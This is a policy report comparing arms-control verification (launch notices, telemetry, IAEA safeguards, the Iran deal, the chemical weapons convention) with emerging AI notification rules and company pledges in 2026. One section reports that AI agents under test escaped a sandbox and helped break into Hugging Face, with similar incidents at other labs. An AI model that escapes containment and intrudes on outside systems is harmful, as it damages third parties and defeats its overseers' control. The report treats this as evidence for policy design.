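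The agreement that Washington and Moscow signed on 31 May 1988 requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads will land. It is valid for four days, and the launching country need not send another message if the launch slips within that window or never happens. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only give the launch area as a body of water or a quarter of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres, so the notice reveals little about where the submarine is.

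Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, compare this agreement with later ones between other nuclear powers.

| Agreement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Launch window |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1988 | All ICBMs and SLBMs | 24 hours | 4 days |
| India-Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, but not from submerged submarines | 72 hours | 5 days |
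| Russia-China, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in specified directions, and space rockets | 24 hours | 14 days |

Radar and satellite operators can compare what they see with the time and place announced in such a notice. If a country carries out a covered launch without notice, it has broken the agreement. But the notice does not reveal how many warheads the missile carries, how accurate it is or whether it is a new design, and it does not prove that the launch is a test. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before attacking the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik ballistic missile. The notice let Washington know that the missile was not headed for the United States.

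The 1988 agreement has outlasted almost every other US-Russian arms control arrangement. Russia said in October 2023 that it was still sending notices, although it had suspended the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. That treaty expired in February 2026, and Alberque and colleagues infer from the absence of accusations that the notices continue. This is weak evidence because the governments keep most compliance information confidential.

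More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to run a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data from their early-warning systems, and to notify each other before and after a much wider range of launches. They argued over missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and never put either plan into operation. The 1988 agreement probably lasted partly because it required so little.

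China has no formal launch notification agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that Beijing may fear that advance notice would help American intelligence prepare to watch its tests. But on 25 September 2024, China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980, and said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand. Press reports named the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. The notice was voluntary and covered a single launch, whereas by the Pentagon's count China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined.

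China has a binding launch notification agreement with Russia, which wanted one because most Chinese ICBM tests head north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The two countries have extended it to December 2030. It requires notice both before and after a launch, but lets each side skip the advance notice for one launch in the first five years and for two launches a year after that. An unannounced launch is therefore not necessarily a violation, which removes much of the benefit of requiring notice.

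### Telemetry

To learn what a missile can do, an outside observer needs measurements from the flight. Engineers need them too, so they fit test missiles with sensors and radio the readings to the ground. These readings, called telemetry, include acceleration, temperature and stage separation times, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation.

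A foreign receiver can pick up the same signals. In the late 1960s, the United States installed a system on Shemya Island in Alaska to collect telemetry from Soviet missiles landing on Kamchatka, according to a historical brochure from the U.S. Department of Defense (2016). Because the missiles kept landing in the same place, the Americans could build a receiver for that one task and leave it there.

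Telemetry can help an analyst to count warheads. A missile's last stage releases them one at a time, and its acceleration equals its thrust divided by its mass. Suppose the stage and its load have a mass of 2,000 kilograms and it releases a 200-kilogram warhead. If the thrust stays the same and the fuel burned in the meantime is negligible, the acceleration rises by a factor of

2,000 / 1,800 ≈ 1.11

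Each release produces another such jump. Encryption would hide the jumps from a foreign analyst but not from the missile's own engineers.

The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, banned encrypting or otherwise withholding telemetry only where this impeded verification. Sidney Graybeal, who had led the American side of the ABM Treaty's commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was wise to leave the rule vague. The United States could not have complained that the Soviet Union had encrypted an important channel without revealing which channels it could intercept and which it needed.

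START, signed in 1991, largely removed this problem by requiring both countries to disclose the data from every ICBM and SLBM flight test. They had to take measurements on board and broadcast them without encryption, with limited exceptions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they also had to exchange tapes of the broadcasts, along with acceleration profiles and the information needed to interpret the data. The treaty restricted jamming and storing readings in a recoverable capsule instead of broadcasting them. The exchange mattered even to a country with good receivers. In *NRO's Telemetry Signal Parameters*, the American spy satellite agency judged what it could collect from Soviet tests to be "adequate but not robust" and recommended exchanging tapes.

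START limited the total payload that each side's missiles could carry and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so telemetry from test flights helped to check compliance. New START, signed in 2010, dropped these rules and relied on inspectors to count the warheads on individual missiles. The State Department concluded that it no longer needed telemetry for verification, and Russia had argued during the negotiations against sharing any. The two sides compromised on an annual exchange of telemetry from equal numbers of launches, up to five each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, allowed a country to encrypt telemetry from its other launches and excluded data from the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads.

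Russia stopped sending telemetry when it suspended New START in 2023, and the United States responded in kind, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. Since the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty has required either country to share flight data, though each must still give the other 24 hours' notice of a launch.

### Whether test limits slowed development

Missile engineers can simulate a flight, fire engines on a stand and test heat shields on the ground, but only a flight test puts the whole missile through launch, stage separation and re-entry in sequence. Graybeal told the senators that a country cheating on a test limit would probably suffer delays and end up with a less reliable weapon if it couldn't test in the best way. The State Department reasoned similarly about the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could not reach most of the United States. It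 was confident that it would detect the long-range flight tests needed to turn the SS-20 into an ICBM. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Graybeal nor the State Department cited a weapon that a test limit had delayed.

The ABM Treaty's range rules were not designed to slow work on the permitted systems. In April 1972 the American delegation said one of its objectives was "not to prevent testing of ABM components". From 1971 the Soviet Union installed several radars for a new ABM system at its ranges. By 1979 American analysts thought a complete site of this type would take about half a year to build, whereas some of the older radars had taken years each. They thought a nationwide defence would still take years. The Soviet Union had developed a system it could deploy faster, while apparently staying within the rules on where to test it.

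The outright bans may have done more. The State Department found in 1979 that the Soviet Union had no mobile ABM system or components for one. The ban may have been the reason, or Soviet planners may never have much wanted a mobile system.

The launch agreements can't settle whether a limit on tests slows development, because none of them capped the number of flights. START's rules did make some testing more awkward, without preventing it. An American target rocket for missile defence tests used the first stage of a retired submarine missile, so the treaty restricted where it could be launched and required the United States to share its flight data. Measuring a limit's effect on development would require a cap low enough to force developers to give up tests they wanted, and some idea of how fast they would have progressed without it. A cap on large AI training runs could limit development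 more directly, because the run itself produces the model, but it would not cover small experiments.

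## Declared nuclear and chemical facilities in civilian industry

Civilian plants pose a different problem for inspectors than government weapons test sites and missile ranges do, because the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work. A plant that enriches uranium for power reactors could enrich it further for a bomb, just as a data centre that trains a permitted AI model could train a forbidden one.

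### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The model agreement for these safeguards, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), starts with the state's own accounts. The state lists its nuclear material soon after the agreement takes effect. It then divides its facilities into accounting areas and reports whatever enters or leaves each one. From time to time, the operator also measures everything inside. The amount missing from the accounts is

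material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700, ships 650 and finds 145 at the end. Five kilograms are unaccounted for. If the measurements of the incoming plutonium are uncertain by 1%, or 7 kilograms, the whole discrepancy may be measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, at 8 kilograms. At a large plant, measurement error can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a weapon.

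For this reason the IAEA also watches the plant between measurements. The state supplies design information, including the plant's location, capacity and layout, and the route material takes through it. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches, and use the design to choose where to take measurements and put seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements while the inspectors are away. IAEA figures posted by the American Nuclear Society for a 2021 meeting list 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras for 1,314 facilities and other locations.

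On routine visits, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, measure material and take samples. The model agreement limits the time they can spend on this. For large plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the amount of material in kilograms, weighted by type. The maximum therefore doubles when the amount of material quadruples. How often inspectors visit depends partly on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks for pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

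The agreement also protects the operator's secrets. Inspectors can study sensitive drawings on the state's premises without taking copies. The state can ask for a separate accounting area around a secret process step, which lets inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself. An AI agreement could treat a developer's training code the same way.

Chip time would be harder to account for than plutonium. If the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example ran at full speed for 90 days, an inspector who measured its computation to within 1% could still be wrong by 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Chip time is also gone once used, so an inspector needs records made at the time to know what it produced, whereas plutonium that leaves a plant still exists and may be found later.

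### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had accepted safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspectors had never entered. The model agreement gives routine inspectors access only to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have specified in advance. It also provides for special inspections elsewhere, but the IAEA must first consult the state and normally needs its agreement.

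*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old system in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. It could show that a state's declaration was correct, but provided little evidence of whether it was complete.

The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare far more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make nuclear equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice. The IAEA calls this complementary access.

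The Additional Protocol is voluntary, however. The Hiroshima Report 2023, from Hiroshima for Peace, counts 45 countries that had comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded only that declared material in those countries remained in peaceful use. Even under the protocol, verification takes place mostly at known sites. Between July 2021 and June 2022, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of design information and 140 complementary accesses, so complementary accesses made up less than 5% of the total.

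After dismantling its nuclear weapons, South Africa gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere". To check that the country's declaration was complete, inspectors had to reconstruct the history of the weapons programme. But South Africa wanted to prove that it had nothing left to hide, while a treaty's drafters worry about states that are trying to conceal something.

### When a state must declare a new plant

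Code 3.1, a provision in the detailed arrangements under each state's main agreement with the IAEA, sets the timing of declarations. The original version normally required design information no later than 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material. By then a state could have nearly finished building it. In 1992, the year after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board changed the rule. A state that accepts the modified version must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

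Under the modified rule, early notice gives inspectors time to plan, and an undeclared enrichment plant is a violation even while it is under construction. A satellite photograph of the construction site does not prove a violation under the old rule, because the state can say that it intended to declare the plant later.

Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the old rule. According to the news agency Trend, Iran argued that it had never ratified the change. The IAEA answered that neither side could suspend the arrangement alone.

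On 21 September 2009, Iran revealed that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran said it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007 and would start operating the plant in 2011. On those dates, Iran gave notice at least nine months before the old rule required it, which was July 2010 at the earliest, but about two years after the modified rule did. Some governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, while Iran still accepted the modified rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) noted that, if they were right, Iran had broken the rule even on its own view of the law.

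The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), which predates the Fordow announcement, found Iran's conduct inconsistent with the detailed arrangements. But the main agreement required information only "as early as possible" before material arrived, and for 22 years the IAEA had accepted 180 days' notice as early enough. The adviser therefore found it difficult to call Iran's return to the 180-day rule a breach of the agreement itself. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by putting the notice period in its main text and stating that no party can suspend it alone.

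Iran said that it built Fordow as a backup in case its main enrichment plant at Natanz was attacked. The IAEA doubted that this fully explained Fordow's purpose, and secrecy would also have suited a plant meant for weapons. But the concern about attack was real, and Israel and the United States bombed both Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Declaring a site reveals its location, so governments that regard AI data centres as military assets may have similar reasons to keep some of them off a list.

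### The Iran deal's limits on centrifuge research

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is the closest precedent for limiting research by location. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope U-235, which sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier U-238. With better centrifuges, a country can make bomb material faster and with fewer machines, which it can hide in a smaller building. The negotiators therefore restricted the development of new models (the "IR" types below) as well as the number of old ones in use. The table gives the main terms from the deal's first annex.

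| Activity | Where Iran could do it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Natanz | 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges for 10 years; enrichment no higher than 3.67% for 15 years |
| Testing new centrifuges with uranium | The pilot plant at Natanz, for 15 years | Only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 for 10 years |
| Testing new centrifuges without uranium | The Natanz pilot plant and a research centre in Tehran | For 10 years, seven named types and at most two machines of each |
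| Enrichment or enrichment research at Fordow | Nowhere on the site | Banned for 15 years |

The permitted research was to expand after eight and a half years, when Iran could begin testing up to 30 IR-6 and 30 IR-8 centrifuges. Until then its engineers could learn how a new design performed, but not run it on an industrial scale. Iran also had to use welded pipes to remix the enriched and depleted uranium from its IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades, so that the tests produced knowledge but no usable enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to permit an experiment and require the developer to delete the trained model. Inspectors could examine the pipes in Iran, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model.

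Small centrifuge tests are easy to hide, so the Iran nuclear deal added a second check to the monitoring of test halls. For 20 years, the IAEA could also monitor the production of rotors and bellows, which are specialised centrifuge parts. Someone building a secret test hall would then have needed a secret supply of parts as well. Monitoring AI chips could serve the same purpose in an agreement on AI research, although the world has far more chips in ordinary use than Iran ever had centrifuges.

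The deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) says that Iran at first kept to the limits after the US withdrawal, and that IAEA reports confirmed this. As American sanctions returned, Iran abandoned the limits in stages, and within a few years it was enriching uranium in large cascades of the newer centrifuges. The limits on research had lasted less than four years. They depended on Iran's continued acceptance and could not remove what its engineers had already learned.

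In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, which it had resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Such a gap in monitoring remains after inspectors return, because they cannot observe past production.

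The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60% that is about 265 kilograms of U-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In autumn 2025 the UN Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force, requiring it to suspend all enrichment work, including research. The formal limit therefore became much stricter after the inspectors who could check it had left.

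The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By early June, the IAEA had returned to only one of Iran's declared sites, the Bushehr power station. IAEA guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but the agency had seen none of Iran's for about a year, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held some of the stock, but could not show what the vehicles carried. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*.

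Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but the IAEA cancelled its first visit when the bombing started. In June 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had not seen it in November. Without an exact location or access, inspectors can learn little from a declaration beyond the state's acknowledgement that it has a plant.

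### One small facility for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets states make small amounts of even the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, for research, medicine and protection against attack. No state may hold more than one tonne of these "Schedule 1" chemicals in total. Most of the permitted production must take place at a single small-scale, government-approved facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These equipment limits restrict how much a dishonest operator could make between inspections. Similarly, an AI agreement could limit the chips at a research site as well as the declared size of each run.

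Smaller exceptions allow each state to make up to 10 kilograms a year at one other facility for protective purposes, and approved research or medical facilities to make up to the same amount each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare that production. The drafters thus accepted that inspectors could not monitor every laboratory, and concentrated on quantities that might matter in war.

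A state must declare a new single small-scale facility, and describe it in detail, at least 180 days before the facility starts operating. The IAEA's old Code 3.1 set the same interval, but such late notice is less risky here because 100-litre vessels could not quickly produce enough chemical agent for an arsenal, whereas a finished centrifuge plant could produce material for several bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspects the facility. It also inspects ordinary chemical plants that handle less dangerous substances.

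If a member suspects undeclared activity at a site in another member state, it can demand a challenge inspection. Inspectors can set out on 12 hours' notice, and Wasil and colleagues note that the accused state cannot refuse the inspection. However, the Convention lets that state keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, and shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

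No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states have not used this right when a great power protected the suspect. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW has investigated alleged chemical attacks in Syria by other means, and in 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights. Russia then blocked tougher action in the UN Security Council. The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no way to measure how much from a record with no known uses.

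### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspections and no agency to carry them out. States share some information voluntarily and raise suspicions with one another or with the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

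An accounting system works poorly for biology because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, and can destroy the stock before a visit. In the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to fears for companies' proprietary information. American officials also said that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. Closer inspection would catch more cheats but would also expose more proprietary information.

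One hidden copy of a trained AI model is enough to make more, as with a pathogen, so most proposals for AI inspections focus on the hardware.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for a body that would set safety standards, monitor advanced chips and spread the benefits of the technology. It also discusses a stricter plan from Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI safety institute, for an "island", a secure international laboratory that would be the only place where anyone could research superintelligence. This goes further than the chemical convention, which allows each state its own small facility. Inspectors would still have to search every country for forbidden work.

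Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. She rates a database of public information as the most feasible of the three she discusses in detail. The IAEA already runs one, which collects news, scientific papers and other material twice a day for analysts to check by hand. Researchers could build a version for AI without asking any government. She rates an inventory of all the hardware in a data centre as much less feasible, since only an agency with legal powers could demand it. But the IAEA treats public information as a supplement to material accounts, so the database would be the easiest tool to copy but would do the least on its own.

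Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification provisions in 33 arms control treaties. Provisions in two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while provisions in treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time. They recommend a new agency with many members, similar to the OPCW, that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. A suspicious computing pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

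This would remove one reason challenge inspections go unused. The members would still have to agree on what counts as suspicious, and an accused state could still refuse entry, as Iran has done. The figures also show what past negotiators chose, but not whether those choices worked. If only the United States and China agreed to a limit, the same data would suggest that each country should inspect the other.

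Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list limits to the comparison with older treaties. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They add that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the difference, because chemical inspectors also deal with phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. However, a chemical test can identify phosgene, and no comparable test shows whether an AI model is dangerous.

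Wasil's main reservation is about enforcement. The IAEA can investigate and report, but it leaves punishment to its members and the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. As recognised nuclear powers, both countries also have "voluntary offer" safeguards agreements, under which they list the facilities they are willing to open and the IAEA chooses from that list. An AI agency with the same powers could inspect only the American and Chinese data centres that their governments had offered.

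## Notification duties and company commitments in force in 2026

No international agency inspects AI data centres, so governments learn about large training runs through their own laws, export licences and what companies choose to tell them. Most of these measures produce a report only after a model is finished or something has gone wrong. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which can require notice before a run begins.

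### The European notice

The duty applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market under its own name) must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier.

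Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so they usually know early whether a model's training computation will exceed the threshold. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total before starting the main pre-training run, and to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they should keep tracking the computation throughout the model's life. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

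A developer doesn't need permission to start, however, or have to wait for a reply. Suppose a company finishes its estimate just before a run starts and takes the full two weeks to send the notice. By then, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example will have performed about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost five times the threshold. The "without delay" requirement should prevent this, but only the company knows when it finished its estimate. The US-Soviet missile agreement avoids this problem because its 24-hour deadline is measured back from the launch, which the other side can observe.

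In its notice, the company must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. The guidelines don't require it to say where the run will take place or when it will start, so the Commission could not match the notice to a particular data centre.

The rules are stricter on cumulative training. The European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting up a training run. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a second company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the model was trained with 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the second company could add about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold for a new model, without having to notify anyone.

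The duty is also limited to models that a company intends to place on the EU market. Lawmakers reasoned that early notice helps the Commission's AI Office anticipate new models reaching the market, according to *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* on ai-act-law.eu. That makes sense in a law about products, but an agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover models that nobody plans to sell, including any that a government trains for itself.

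### What the Commission can check

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher amount is the maximum. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider.

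The AI Office used the powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

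An evaluation reveals little about how much computation went into a model. To test a declared FLOP figure, the AI Office would have to use the technical documentation, which providers must hand over on request. It covers the model's design, training data, computing resources and energy use. The office's staff could then compare an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size, as Erben and colleagues suggest. This would catch a careless error, but a company that wanted to deceive the Commission could make the figures agree, since it supplies all of them.

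### The American rule of 2023 and the state laws

The United States once had a federal rule that came closer to a system of declared sites. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about ongoing and planned training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

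A cluster counted as large if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, that takes 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example. A cluster of 50,000 chips, at the speeds assumed in that example, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The company would have had to report the run, but not the cluster's location.

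In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter, including plans for the following six months. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order had given the government advance notice but did not provide for inspections to verify companies' reports.

California, New York and Illinois have since legislated on frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, and large developers must also publish their safety plans. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries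 of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither California nor New York requires a company to announce a training run before it starts. California can fine a developer for a false report, but it has no inspectors to check reports, so detecting false ones depends heavily on whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

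### Export licences as early warning

A government that controls the supply of chips can ask about a cluster before anyone builds it. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted an export rule to do this on a large scale. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the rule would have sorted foreign buyers by how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips they wanted. The details are uncertain because this account relies on press leaks and is critical of the draft.

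Purchases below 1,000 chips would have faced the lightest checks. For larger purchases, buyers would have needed advance approval from the US government, and would probably have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, its customers and the design of the models. American officials might also have inspected the servers. For more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient to invest in American AI.

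These tiers cover a wide range. If a GB300 peaks at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that, 1,000 chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, just under the EU's threshold, and 200,000 would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷, about five times the example run. The rule would thus have revealed most clusters outside the United States able to train a frontier model on American chips. But the draft alarmed investors and divided the administration, which withdrew it on 13 March.

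On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a more targeted rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the rule among the main strains on US-Chinese relations. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

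An application for such a licence gives the US government notice of new computing capacity, possibly months before a training run. It doesn't reveal what the buyer will train, and only the United States receives the information. It also covers only chips that the United States controls, so a Chinese cluster built from Chinese chips would require no application. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

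### Tests that did not stay inside the test site

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), two of its models produced more than 700 agents that helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins during its own tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

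These incidents exposed a gap in European law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model still under test. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On this view, an experiment can become subject to the Act partway through because of something the model does. The companies may challenge that interpretation in court.

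Incident reports also give regulators incomplete information. Providers must report serious incidents immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen confirmed in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The AI Office checks these reports mainly by questioning the companies, and has asked both how many incidents there were and which took place in Europe.

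A declared AI test site has to keep the systems tested there from getting out. The 1963 nuclear test ban has a similar rule, which forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. An AI agreement could require each site to use a network with no route to outside systems. But OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed. Inspectors would have to try to break out of the site's network themselves, since the operator may mistakenly believe it is sealed.

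### Promises by the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

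This promise could be more useful for advance notice than any of the American laws, because an evaluator inside a company could learn of a large run while staff were still planning it. American inspectors at the gate of the Russian missile factory had a similar advantage, but they worked for the other party and had a treaty right to be there. A company can ask its invited evaluators to leave, and it is not required to warn any government about what they see. Whether the evaluators improve on existing practice will depend on what they are allowed to look at and whom they are allowed to tell.

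On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways" (quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

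Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these milestones from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems unexpectedly |
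| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these milestones requires a company to tell the government about a training run or a cluster. Unlike the state laws, the Accord provides for an outside auditor to examine a company's controls. But the company hires the auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. The Accord creates no legal penalty if the auditor finds a serious problem.

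### The channel between Washington and Beijing

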